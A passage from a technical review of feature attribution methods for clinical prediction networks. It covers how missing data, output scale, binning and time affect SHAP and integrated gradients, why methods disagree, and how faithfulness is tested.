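A network can use gaps even without the flag. If a developer fills every gap in creatinine with the same number, the network can learn that this number means "no test". More elaborate estimates may also reveal which values were missing. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* used a separate network to fill the gaps, and acknowledges that the prediction model can still partly access the pattern of measurement. In both cases, an attribution method would credit the creatinine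 value with an effect that comes from the absence of a test.

Some tree-based models accept missing values directly, and SHAP then assigns an attribution to the missing value. *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation* (2021) describes hospital data in which staff measured blood glucose mainly in patients with diabetes. A missing glucose value could then raise or lower a prediction substantially, because it suggests that the patient does not have diabetes.

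Carrying values forward also makes the timing of an attribution unclear. A share given to creatinine at 2 p.m. may be based on a blood sample taken at 6 a.m.

### Filling the gaps

Imputation means replacing missing values with estimates. The simplest version uses the variable's mean, and more careful versions predict the missing value from the patient's other data. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data*, prove what the mean does to a linear model with one input. The Shapley value of that input is

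$$\phi = \beta\,(x - \bar{x})$$

where $\beta$ is the model's coefficient and $\bar{x}$ is the mean. A gap filled with the mean has $x = \bar{x}$, so its share is exactly zero, whether the true value was normal or dangerously high.

The same thing happens in any network if a user computes integrated gradients from a mean baseline. In TPC, for example, Rocheteau and colleagues replace a missing height or weight with the mean and add a flag to mark the gap. With their baseline, the filled-in height gets zero attribution, and the flag gets the attribution for any effect of the missing measurement. This is sensible, but it depends on having the flag.

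Vo and colleagues measured how imputation changes SHAP values by deleting 20 to 80% of the values from public datasets at random, filling the gaps, and comparing the results with SHAP values from the complete data. Imputation methods that gave better predictions did not always preserve the SHAP values better. With 60% of the values missing from a dataset of Californian house prices, filling gaps with the mean gave a prediction error of 0.253, slightly better than the 0.270 of DIMV, which estimates each missing value from the other variables. But the error in the SHAP values was 0.134 with the mean and 0.076 with DIMV.

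They also report that XGBoost, which they ran on the data with gaps, had by far the largest SHAP errors. This result is harder to interpret because they describe the reference model as a linear regression, so part of the difference may come from comparing two kinds of model.

In *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, Golchian and Wright (2025) found in simulations that filling each gap in the data only once made the confidence intervals for SHAP importance too narrow. The intervals missed the true importance more often than the stated 5% of the time, because single imputation treats a guess as if it were a measurement. Multiple imputation fills each gap several times with different plausible values and includes the spread between them in the uncertainty. In most cases, only this approach came close to the intended 95% coverage.

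One study deleted 40% of the values in a dataset of 1,599 wines and then predicted each wine's quality. The mean squared error was 0.41 with complete data, 0.48 with mean imputation and 0.42 with multiple imputation. Alcohol was the most important feature, and mean imputation greatly understated its importance, although the order of the features stayed broadly the same. The direction of this error is not predictable, since mean imputation biased SHAP importance upwards in the study's linear simulations.

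These results show that imputation can distort attributions, but not how much it does so in intensive care, because wine and house price data lack the deliberate gaps of a hospital record. There is less clinical evidence. In *Mission imputable*, the SHAP ranking for diagnosing COVID-19 was consistent between complete and imputed data, but the ranking for predicting deterioration shifted. Vo and colleagues also summarise an earlier study in which multiple imputation gave more stable rankings than mean imputation.

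A developer may have to choose between a more accurate forecast and an explanation that refers only to real measurements. *The Challenge of Imputation in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) reports an average error of 2.08 days with multiple imputation and 2.46 days with indicator variables for laboratory results and vital signs. The less accurate model may still be preferable if clinicians will see its explanations, because imputation could lead them to spend time on a potassium level that nobody measured.

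### Days or proportions

TPC's final layers apply an exponential function, so the part of the network before it computes the logarithm of the stay. A user can explain either the logarithm or the number of days, and the two give different attributions. For the toy patient with both problems and a baseline with neither, the Shapley values of the logarithm are

$$\phi_v = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\ln\tfrac{6}{2} + \ln\tfrac{10}{2}\right) = 1.35, \qquad \phi_c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\ln\tfrac{10}{6} + \ln\tfrac{2}{2}\right) = 0.26$$

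Undoing the logarithm turns these attributions into factors. Ventilation multiplies the forecast by 3.87 and creatinine by 1.29, which together raise it from 2 days to 10. Creatinine's share of the total is 25% in days but only 16% on the logarithmic scale, because it adds its 4 days only when the forecast is already 6, and a rise from 6 to 10 is proportionally much smaller than a rise from 2 to 6.

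A factor's effect in days depends on the forecast it multiplies. Multiplying by 1.29 adds 0.58 days to a forecast of 2 days, but 2.25 days to one that ventilation has already raised to 7.75 days. A chart that labels logarithmic attributions as days or adds up the factors would be wrong.

The scale also affects global rankings. Suppose one variable raises a patient's forecast from 25 days to 30, while another raises a different patient's forecast from 1 day to 2. The first effect is larger in days (5 against 1), but the second is larger on the logarithmic scale (0.69 against 0.18). A ranking in days therefore gives more weight to long stays, which may suit a bed manager, while a logarithmic ranking counts a doubling the same for every patient.

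The reference forecast that SHAP values start from also depends on whether forecasts are averaged in days or on a log scale. The four toy patients have an average forecast of 5 days, but averaging the logarithms of their forecasts and converting back gives 3.9 days.

### Bins and survival curves

When a model predicts whether a stay will exceed a threshold, the choice of threshold can determine which input is important. Suppose a hospital converts the toy forecast into a yes or no for whether the stay will exceed 5 days. Ventilation alone is enough for a yes, so it gets all the credit and creatinine gets none. With a threshold of 7 days, only patients with both problems get a yes, so each input gets half the credit. With a threshold of 12 days, nobody gets a yes, so both inputs get zero.

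A network that sorts stays into several bins gives a probability for each bin, and each probability has its own attributions. Suppose ventilation changes the probabilities of a short, moderate and long stay from 50%, 30% and 20% to 20%, 30% and 50%. Its attribution is −30 percentage points for the short bin, zero for the moderate bin and 30 for the long bin. Somebody who looked only at the moderate bin would conclude that ventilation made no difference. An input's attributions across all the bins add up to zero because the probabilities always add up to 100%.

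Survival models need no threshold because they predict the chance that the patient will still be in hospital on each future day. *Interpretable machine learning for time-to-event prediction in medicine and healthcare* (Baniecki, Sobieski and colleagues, 2023) explains such models with SurvSHAP(t), which calculates Shapley values separately for each day, so each input has one attribution per day instead of a single number.

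If the toy forecasts were certain, so that every patient left exactly when the network predicted, the patient with both problems would have these attributions:

| Period | Ventilation | Creatinine |
|---|---|---|
| Up to day 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Day 2 to day 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Day 6 to day 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After day 10 | 0 | 0 |

In the forecast, ventilation accounts for the patient still being in hospital on day 4, and ventilation and creatinine share the credit on day 8. Adding up each column over time gives 6 days for ventilation and 2 for creatinine, which are the Shapley values of the original forecast. The totals match because the area under a survival curve is the expected stay and Shapley values are additive. The areas under the attribution curves therefore divide the expected stay among the inputs.

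Baniecki and colleagues used SurvSHAP(t) to explain a model that predicted the time from a chest X-ray to discharge for 1,235 patients in Warsaw. The model was made of boosted decision trees, which had predicted better than the neural networks they tried. One of the most influential inputs was whether the image showed medical devices such as tubing. When the image showed devices, the average predicted chance of still being in hospital after 20 days was 0.25 higher. Devices usually indicate a severe condition, so this is another case where the model depends on what staff have done for the patient.

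About 20% of the outcomes in the Warsaw data are censored, meaning we know only that the stay lasted at least a certain time. Some are censored because the patient died. TPC's target instead counts a death as the end of the stay, so a sign of severe illness is more likely to shorten TPC's forecast than that of a survival model that censors deaths.

### Forecasts that change every hour

An input's attribution can change when a network updates its forecast, even if the input itself has not changed. Suppose the toy patient is on a ventilator with normal creatinine at 9:00, and a raised creatinine result arrives at 10:00. The forecast rises from 6 days to 10. Ventilation's Shapley value, measured against a baseline with neither problem, rises from 4 days to 6, although the ventilation has not changed. The extra 2 days are ventilation's share of the interaction with creatinine.

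A clinician who wants to know why the forecast has changed could use the patient's own record at 9:00 as the baseline. The patient is already ventilated in that record, as in the first table, so creatinine gets all 4 days of the change. But these attributions cannot explain why the forecast was 6 days at 9:00.

Predicting remaining length of stay further complicates attribution, because the forecast should fall by about a day each day even if the patient's condition is stable. TPC has an input for the position in the stay, and an attribution method may assign much of that fall to it. The forecasts also become more reliable with time. Rocheteau and colleagues found that the network tends to underestimate very long stays on the first day and needs one or two days of data before it predicts a very long stay. Their published ranking of variables explains forecasts at 24 hours, and the important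 variables could be different on day five.

The number of attributions grows quickly over a stay. TPC makes 116 hourly forecasts in the first five days, which gives about 1.26 million combinations of forecast and input. For the circulatory failure network that Yadav and Subbian studied, a full set of attributions for one week-long record contains about 939 million numbers. They point out that there is no established way to combine these into a single picture, whether by averaging, a moving window or another method.

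Yadav and Subbian applied 14 methods to this network, which predicts whether circulatory failure will begin within the next 12 hours. The gradient-based methods, occlusion and permutation all gave markedly different maps five minutes apart. The gradient-based and SHAP-based methods attributed most of the prediction to the current step, so their maps were almost blank for the hours before the failure.

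FIT, which measures how each new observation shifts the prediction, also gave abrupt scores. Temporal integrated gradients gave somewhat smoother scores, but these were concentrated on one or two variables. Scores from RETAIN, the attention-based network for health records, covered a narrow range and became large mainly after the failure had begun.

All of this evidence comes from maps of the same two patients, and several published figures show only one of them. Yadav and Subbian judged the maps by eye and did not test whether removing the highlighted measurements changed the forecasts. They expected similar maps because a patient's state should not change much in five minutes, but a network can react sharply to one new reading.

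The choice of time steps also weakens the comparison. The prediction task covers only patients who are not already in circulatory failure, but the neighbouring maps come from the middle of an episode of failure. The network had no defined target at those steps, so its output there may be erratic for reasons unrelated to the attribution methods.

They also found that occlusion and permutation assigned some of the credit for a forecast to measurements from later time steps. This is an error regardless of what anyone expects about patients, because the network has a mask that blocks all later data. Changing a later measurement cannot change an earlier forecast, so its attribution should be exactly zero. The error probably comes from how the software ran the methods or combined the forecasts, and a developer can easily check for it by confirming that the attribution is zero for every later time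 step.

Yadav and Subbian recommend learned masks, which search for the measurements that are enough to preserve the network's output. Dynamask and ExtremalMask gave smoother maps than the other methods, with higher scores shortly before the failure began. These results are a reason to investigate them further, but the comparison favours them because each produces one map for the whole week, which cannot change between forecasts, while the gradient-based and occlusion methods produce a new map for every forecast. Dynamask also benefits from a smoothness penalty, which ExtremalMask lacks, so ExtremalMask's smooth maps are better evidence.

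The maps show high scores before the failure, as a doctor would hope to see, which makes them plausible but doesn't show that they are faithful. Yadav and Subbian intend the maps for developers debugging a model, not for clinicians at the bedside. If the network does react to single readings, an abrupt map may be more useful to a developer, because a smooth one would hide that behavior.

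## Why do the methods disagree, and can one be proved right?

When the toy patient with both problems is compared with a patient with neither, the Shapley value attributes 2 days to creatinine, integrated gradients 2.67, LIME 2.92 and occlusion 4. All four numbers are calculated correctly. On hospital records, the methods can also differ in which variables they rank as most important and in whether those variables lengthened or shortened the forecast. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, infer from such differences that at least some of the explanations must be incorrect. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, argue instead that explanations can differ and still be accurate, because different methods describe how the network responds to different changes in its input.

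### How to measure agreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies what they would count as a disagreement. Most mentioned different top features, a different order among them, or opposite signs. Almost nobody compared the sizes of the attributions, which 24 of the 25 considered incomparable across methods. Krishna and colleagues therefore based their measures on ranks and signs. Feature agreement is the fraction of the top $k$ features that two explanations, $A$ and $B$, have in common:

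$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)|}{k}$$

The top features are those with the largest absolute attributions. Three stricter measures also divide by $k$. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, sign agreement only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if it has the same position and sign.

Two other measures compare how two explanations order any set of features the user chooses. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Pairwise rank agreement is the fraction of pairs of features that both explanations put in the same order.

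Suppose two methods explain why a patient's forecast is 4.8 days above the baseline:

| Variable | Method A (days) | Rank | Method B (days) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator pressure | +3.2 | 1 | +2.4 | 1 |
| Creatinine | +1.7 | 2 | +0.5 | 4 |
| Heart rate | −0.9 | 3 | +0.8 | 3 |
| Age | +0.6 | 4 | +1.0 | 2 |
| Potassium | +0.2 | 5 | +0.1 | 5 |

With $k = 4$, both lists contain the same four variables, so feature agreement is 1. Sign agreement is 0.75 because the methods disagree about heart rate. Rank agreement is 0.5, since only ventilator pressure and heart rate keep their positions, and signed rank agreement is 0.25. Over all five variables, the squared differences in rank add up to 8, so the rank correlation is

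$$1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{5 \times (5^2 - 1)} = 0.6$$

Seven of the ten pairs have the same order in both explanations, so pairwise rank agreement is 0.7. A paper could truthfully report full agreement or 25% agreement for them, depending on the measure.

Feature agreement can also be high by chance. Two top-five lists drawn from seven features must share at least three features, and two random lists would share 3.6 on average, a feature agreement of 0.71.

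None of the measures reflects differences in the size of attributions. All the methods put ventilation first for the toy patient and give both inputs positive attributions, so every measure equals 1, although creatinine's attribution varies by a factor of two across methods. Ignoring size makes sense when the methods use different scales, but integrated gradients and Shapley values with the same baseline divide the same number of days among the inputs, so their sizes are comparable.

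### Disagreement on tabular data

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. One of their datasets has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and another has twenty for each of 1,000 German loan applicants.

For the neural network trained on the defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders on some predictions, giving a negative rank correlation. Rank agreement fell as $k$ grew. Disagreement was stronger for the loan applicants, who have more features, and at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. The methods disagreed even more about an LSTM that classifies news articles, where each word is a feature, and most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top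 11 words. This is discouraging for a network with 4,176 input values, such as TPC, although adding up each variable's attributions over the hours would make the list considerably shorter.

The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs did not agree. A simple linear model shows why. Suppose a forecast rises by 0.05 days per year of age and by 1 day per unit of creatinine. The gradient ranks creatinine first. For a patient who is 40 years older than the baseline patient and has a creatinine level 0.5 units higher, integrated gradients attribute 2 days to age and 0.5 to creatinine, so they rank age first. Both rankings are correct, since the gradient gives the effect of one more unit and integrated gradients give each input's share of the difference between the two patients' forecasts.

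Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 researchers and industry practitioners pairs of explanations for the defendants. They judged that 68% of the pairs mostly or completely disagreed. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0% of the time. In about a third of cases they preferred a method for its theory or publication date, and in another third because its explanation matched their intuition. An explanation that matches intuition is plausible, but that is a poor reason to trust it, because the network may have learned something unexpected.

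Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules, such as using a favourite method, and five had no way to resolve the conflict. Only two suggested measuring how faithful the explanations were.

### Comparisons on health records

On health records, the methods often agree about the most important variable but soon disagree further down the ranking. Duell, Fan and colleagues, in *A Comparison of Explanations Given by Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, explained an XGBoost model that predicts death from lung cancer with 78% accuracy. They used 49,456 artificial patients from the Simulacrum, a dataset that imitates English cancer records. They applied SHAP, LIME and Anchors. Anchors searches for a short if-then rule that is enough to keep the prediction the same, in this study at least 95% of the time.

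For the example patient in the paper, all three methods ranked the spread of the cancer to other parts of the body first. SHAP ranked the lymph nodes second, LIME ranked the tumour's behaviour second, and Anchors listed no second feature. The Anchors result is compatible with the other two, because one feature can be enough to determine a yes-or-no prediction even if others also affect the predicted probability.

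In *An Empirical Comparison of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods for Clinical Data*, Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues (2022) studied patients with traumatic brain injury. Their first model, a support vector machine (a classifier that is not a neural network), used data from 900 patients to predict their condition six months later. For one patient, seven of the eight most important features according to SHAP were also important according to LIME. Anchors gave four rules for the same patient, but only one involved a feature that was important according to SHAP and LIME. Another involved magnesium, which was not among the top 17 features across all patients for either method.

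Nayebi and colleagues' second model was an LSTM that predicts whether the pressure inside the skull will become dangerously high in the next hour. It used 2,880 two-hour windows of monitoring data from only 16 patients. In the example they present, SHAP and LIME disagreed mainly about which time steps mattered. For the pressure that drives blood through the brain, SHAP assigned nearly all the credit to the last 12 time steps, while LIME spread it over the whole window. Nayebi and colleagues suggest that LIME may have done this because they did not limit the number of features it could use.

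One paper concludes that SHAP has the highest fidelity because its scores add up to the model's output. For one patient, the model's output was 0.6, but LIME's scores added up to 0.44. Adding up to the output is a property called completeness, and it doesn't show that an explanation is faithful to the model. Multiplying every LIME score by 1.36 would bring the total to about 0.6 without making the explanation any more accurate.

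Brankovic, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR*, compared SHAP, the coefficients of a logistic regression, and Deep Taylor decomposition, which passes a neural network's output back through its layers and gives no negative scores. They used records from two hospitals in Brisbane to predict which children would return to hospital within 30 days and which adults on the wards would deteriorate within 8 hours. The table shows how much the published top-five lists agree.

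| Pair | Readmission: feature | Readmission: rank | Deterioration: feature | Deterioration: rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP and regression | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| SHAP and Deep Taylor | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Regression and Deep Taylor | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

All three rank the number of previous hospital stays first for readmission. The low scores are harder to interpret because the explanations do not all describe the same model. A regression and a neural network may rely on different variables, so accurate explanations of them could differ. Some differences also matter less than they seem to. For example, oxygen saturation and oxygen flow count as different features, but both can reflect the same breathing problem.

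The larger study by Brankovic and colleagues compared explanations of predictions for individual patients, using XGBoost and a neural network, each trained five times. For deterioration, the methods agreed on the top variable for 84% of patients, on the top two in any order for 20%, and on the top three for less than 3%. For readmission, they agreed on the top variable for 55% and on the top two for less than 1%.

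SHAP's signs were also unreliable for lower-ranked variables. For deterioration, SHAP gave the top variable the same sign in XGBoost and the neural network 99% of the time, but the signs matched for only 58% of all variables. For readmission, the figures were 97% and 41%. A chart showing the direction of every variable would therefore include many directions that depend on the choice of model.

In the ward data, the hospital's system also recorded which measurement later triggered each alert, so the variable each method ranked first can be compared with the actual trigger. Among correctly predicted alerts, the two matched 48% of the time for SHAP on XGBoost, 69% for SHAP on the neural network and 73% for Deep Taylor on the neural network. But administrative variables, such as the length of stay so far, cannot trigger an alert, and they ranked first for 37%, 13% and 2.7% of these patients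 respectively. Without those patients, all three methods matched the trigger 75 to 80% of the time.

Most of the apparent difference between the methods therefore comes from how often each one ranked an administrative variable first. If XGBoost relies heavily on the length of stay, a faithful explanation should show this, even though doing so lowers its match with the recorded triggers. Those triggers are evidence about the patient, so they cannot show which explanation describes the model correctly.

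### Different networks trained on the same data

A network's adjustable numbers start at random values, set by a random seed, and the network trains on patients' records in a random order. Two training runs can therefore produce equally accurate networks that rely on different correlated variables, in which case faithful explanations of the two should differ.

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022), in *Using model explanations to guide deep learning models towards consistent explanations*, measured this effect on six tasks. One was predicting death with an LSTM-based network trained on MIMIC-IV. For each task, they trained ten networks with different seeds and ten with different patient orders, and kept everything else the same. They then computed SHAP values and tested how easily a classifier could tell which of two networks an explanation came from. They define separability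 as

$$S = 2\,|M - 0.5|$$

where $M$ measures the classifier's success. Separability is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 1 if it is always right, and consistency is high when separability is low. On MIMIC-IV the consistency was 0.024, the lowest of the six tasks. It was 0.586 for classifying patients by their long-term blood sugar in a Saudi dataset.

The networks could have had the same top variables despite a consistency of 0.024. If age always had a slightly higher attribution in one network than in another, the classifier could tell the two apart, although a clinician would hardly notice the difference. The MIMIC-IV networks also differed in accuracy. Their average score was 78.0 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 2.8, so some may have learned the task better. The blood sugar networks' scores had a standard deviation of only 0.5, which makes their differences in explanation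 easier to attribute to chance.

Watson and colleagues' remedy is an ensemble of ten networks with different seeds or patient orders. A second network, the discriminator, tries to guess from the SHAP values which of the ten an explanation came from. The ten networks train to predict accurately and to make the discriminator fail:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_i \left[\text{CE}(m_i(x), y) - \beta\, \text{CE}(D(E_i(x)), i)\right]$$

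CE is cross-entropy, a measure of how wrong a classification is. The prediction of network $i$ is $m_i(x)$, the true outcome is $y$, the explanation is $E_i(x)$ and the discriminator's guess is $D(E_i(x))$. The weight $\beta$ sets how much the discriminator matters. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the ten networks' predictions.

This raised consistency on MIMIC-IV from 0.024 to 0.101, which is still low, and the average prediction score fell only from 78.0 to 77.3. For blood sugar, consistency rose from 0.586 to 0.937, but accuracy fell from 83.1% to 72.3%. Watson and colleagues consider the losses in accuracy slight and worth accepting, but few hospitals would want to misclassify another one in ten patients to get more consistent explanations.

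The training objective closely resembles the test of consistency, so some improvement on that test was likely. A second measure, which compares the distributions of the attributions, improved only from 0.155 to 0.179 on MIMIC-IV. A simpler remedy also did better on this dataset. Averaging the weights of the ten most recently saved versions of an ordinary network gave a consistency of 0.153. (The paper's text states that such averaging does not improve consistency, but its own results for MIMIC-IV show that it did.)

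### Eight methods as local approximations

Disagreement about a single network needs a different explanation. Han and colleagues show that LIME and seven other methods all fit a linear model $g$ to the network $f$ around the patient's data $x_0$. Each method chooses the $g$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim Z}\left[\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)\right]$$

where $\xi$ is a random change to the record, $Z$ is the neighbourhood from which the changes come, and $\ell$ is the loss, a measure of how badly $g$ fits $f$. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss.

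| Method | Changes to the record | What the linear model should match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Random noise, shrinking to zero | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous inputs | Random noise | Forecasts |
| Gradient times input | Scaling all inputs by a factor close to 1 | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | Scaling all inputs by a factor between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
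| LIME | Removing random sets of inputs, with more weight on copies close to the patient | Forecasts |
| KernelSHAP | Removing random sets of inputs, with Shapley weights | Forecasts |
| Occlusion | Switching one input at a time | Forecasts |

The gradient's neighbourhood contains only records almost identical to the patient's, while the neighbourhoods of integrated gradients and KernelSHAP extend to the baseline. DeepLIFT does not fit this framework.

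An explanation that is accurate near one input can be badly wrong for another. For the toy patient with both problems, the gradient corresponds to the linear model $8v + 4c - 2$, which matches the toy network exactly wherever the switch is on. For a patient with neither problem, the linear model predicts −2 days, but the network forecasts 2 days.

Han and colleagues generalise this in what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve for the network. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its error reaches at least $d$ in some other neighbourhood. For the toy network, $d$ is 1.33 days, so no linear model can come within a day of all its forecasts. The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of $d$, but in practice it means that nobody can name the best method without first specifying which changes to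 the record matter.

Tests of faithfulness that alter the input favour methods that use the same kind of alteration. Han and colleagues illustrated this with a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. If a method correctly identifies unimportant features, altering them should barely change the prediction. When Han and colleagues replaced the features with zeros, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best.

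*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* proposes choosing between methods by the rule that an explanation of a linear model should recover that model's coefficients. On continuous data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME do this, while the other five methods return each coefficient multiplied by the input's value. The rule suits a user who wants to know the effect of one more unit of creatinine, but a user who wants to divide the predicted days among the inputs needs the multiplied version. The rule also selects different methods for continuous and yes-or-no inputs, and a network like TPC has both.

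### What completeness and linearity cannot guarantee

A user may also draw a conclusion that the attribution does not support, even if the calculation is exact. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that methods with two common properties cannot reliably show how the output would change if one input changed, such as whether a slightly higher creatinine would lengthen the forecast stay.

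The first property is completeness. The second is linearity, which concerns models that are sums of separate functions, one for each input. Linearity requires that input $j$ gets the attribution it would get if its own function, $f_j$, were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. Together, the properties determine the attribution in such a model:

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\left[f_j(X_j)\right]$$

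Here $x_j$ is the patient's value and $X_j$ is a value from the baseline. The formula compares the two but does not account for whether the forecast rises or falls as $x_j$ increases near the patient's value.

A positive attribution does not show that raising an input would raise the forecast, a limit that Kumar and colleagues had already pointed out for Shapley values. Suppose two networks use only creatinine, $c$, scaled from 0 to 1, with a baseline of 0 and a patient's value of 0.5. Network A forecasts $2 + 8c$ days. Network B's forecast rises from 2 days at the baseline to 7 days at 0.4, then falls by 1 day for every further 0.1. Both forecast 6 days for the patient, 4 more than at the baseline, so creatinine's attribution is 4 days in both. If creatinine rises to 0.6, however, network A's forecast lengthens to 6.8 days and network B's shortens to 5.

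An input can also affect the forecast and still get an attribution of zero. If network B's forecast rose only to 3 days before falling at the same rate, it would be 2 days for the patient, the same as at the baseline. Creatinine would then get zero, although raising it to 0.6 would shorten the forecast by another day.

Bilodeau and colleagues express the result in terms of sensitivity and specificity, as for a medical test. Suppose a user who sees an attribution of 4 days concludes with probability $r$ that the forecast would fall. The user is right about network B with probability $r$ and about network A with probability $1 - r$. These probabilities add up to 1, so the user does no better than someone who guesses without looking at the attribution.

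The theorem has three main conditions:

- The input can vary continuously around the patient's value. The proof could extend to inputs with many separate values, but not to a yes-or-no diagnosis code.
- At least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes that the user is asking about. Otherwise the network would have no room to rise or fall in between, as network B does.
- The type of network is flexible enough to represent such rises and falls. Networks built from switches like the toy network's meet this condition if they are reasonably large.

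The theorem concerns the worst case among all possible networks, but Bilodeau and colleagues report that the methods can also fail on average, both for a family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. Training on real patients could also produce a network like network B, though perhaps rarely, because some clinical variables, such as potassium, are dangerous when too low or too high. A patient's low potassium could have a positive attribution compared with a healthy baseline, even though a higher value would shorten the forecast.

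Users can draw more reliable conclusions from attributions if they know more about the network. For example, if a developer has established that the forecast always rises with creatinine, users know the direction of its effect on the forecast. Attributions are also reliable for linear models, and the plain gradient correctly describes the effect of very small changes. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the network repeatedly. A developer could enter 20 potassium values into a patient's record and plot the forecasts, which takes fewer passes through the network than most uses of integrated gradients. The altered records still need to be realistic, and the plot would show how the network responds to potassium, not the effect of treating the patient.

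Agreement between methods does not solve this problem. Both studies by Brankovic and colleagues propose that clinicians should require agreement between sufficiently different methods as one condition for trusting an explanation. However, SHAP and integrated gradients agree perfectly on networks A and B, and neither shows which way the forecast would move.

### When disagreement is a sign of error

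When two calculations should give the same number but don't, at least one is wrong. This can happen with two runs of KernelSHAP on the same network, patient and baseline, or with integrated gradients computed using 20 points and then 300. Using more samples or points should reduce the disagreement. Before comparing methods, a developer should rule out such errors and make sure the methods use the same baseline and output scale.

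The Shapley value attributes 6 days of the forecast to ventilation, and integrated gradients attributes 5.33. Each number is the correct result of its own formula, so more computation will not remove the difference. Because the two inputs produce part of the forecast jointly, neither number can be proved to be ventilation's true share.

A developer can check claims about the network's behaviour. If one explanation suggests that the forecast would fall with a normal creatinine and another suggests that it would not, the developer can run the network with a normal creatinine to see which is right. When the explanations come from two equally accurate networks, each may be right about its own network. In that case, networks can predict equally well from the same records using different variables, so developers should not present either ranking of variables to clinicians as a finding about what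 keeps patients in hospital.

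## How is faithfulness tested, and which methods pass?

Rerunning a network with a changed input can settle a disagreement about one forecast, such as whether a normal creatinine would shorten the predicted stay. Faithfulness tests rerun the network for many patients, so that a developer can compare attribution methods with one another and with a random ranking. Because nobody knows the correct attribution for a real network, each test checks one property that a faithful attribution should have, and a method can do well on one test and badly on another.

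### Removing inputs and keeping inputs

The most common tests use only the ranking of the inputs. If $R$ is the set that a method ranks highest for patient $x$, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = F(x) - F(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = F(x) - F(x_R)$$

where $x_{\setminus R}$ is the record without those inputs and $x_R$ is the record with only those inputs. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, take both measures from work by DeYoung and colleagues on text. Comprehensiveness should be large, because removing important inputs should change the forecast. Sufficiency should be small, because the important inputs should be enough to reproduce it.

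The toy patient with both problems has a forecast of 10 days. Removing ventilation lowers the forecast to 2 days, so a method that ranks ventilation first has a comprehensiveness of 8 days. Keeping only ventilation gives a forecast of 6 days, so the method's sufficiency is 4 days. A method that ranked creatinine first would have a comprehensiveness of 4 days and a sufficiency of 8 days, which is worse on both measures.

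When a network has thousands of inputs, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) avoids relying on a single cut-off for how many count as the most important. The tester removes the top 10% of the inputs, then the top 20%, and so on, and averages the changes in the forecast. In the toy network, removing ventilation alone changes the forecast by 8 days, and removing both inputs also changes it by 8, for an average of 8. Starting with creatinine gives changes of 4 and 8 days, for an average of 6.

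These scores depend only on the ranking, so they do not measure whether the attributed number of days is right. Shapley values, integrated gradients and occlusion all rank ventilation first for the toy patient, so they get identical scores. The scores may not depend on the sign of the attributions either. Yeo and colleagues rank inputs by the absolute size of their attributions, so reversing every sign in an integrated gradients explanation would not change its score.

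The formulas also suit probabilities better than forecasts in days. Removing evidence for a predicted class should lower that class's probability, but removing an important input can make a length-of-stay forecast longer or shorter. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the tester must specify which changes support the explanation for such outputs. Suppose ventilation adds 4 days to a forecast and a recent improvement in breathing subtracts 4. Removing both leaves the forecast unchanged, so comprehensiveness is zero even though both inputs matter. A tester can avoid this by removing the inputs that lengthen the forecast separately from those that shorten it.

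### Retraining after removal

A network may make odd predictions on records with missing inputs because it never trained on any. The remove-and-retrain test (ROAR) deals with this by replacing the top-ranked inputs in every record and training a new network on the altered data. If the ranking was good, the new network should be much less accurate than the original.

In *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset* (2022), Meng, Trinh and colleagues used this test on networks that predict death from the first 24 hours of 43,005 intensive care stays. They replaced 10%, 20% and eventually all of each patient's 3,936 inputs with the variables' means, and calculated the area under the resulting accuracy curve. A smaller area is a better result for the attribution method. For a Transformer, the area was 0.662 with random removal, 0.588 with integrated gradients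 and 0.379 with ArchDetect, which starts from an empty record and adds one input at a time.

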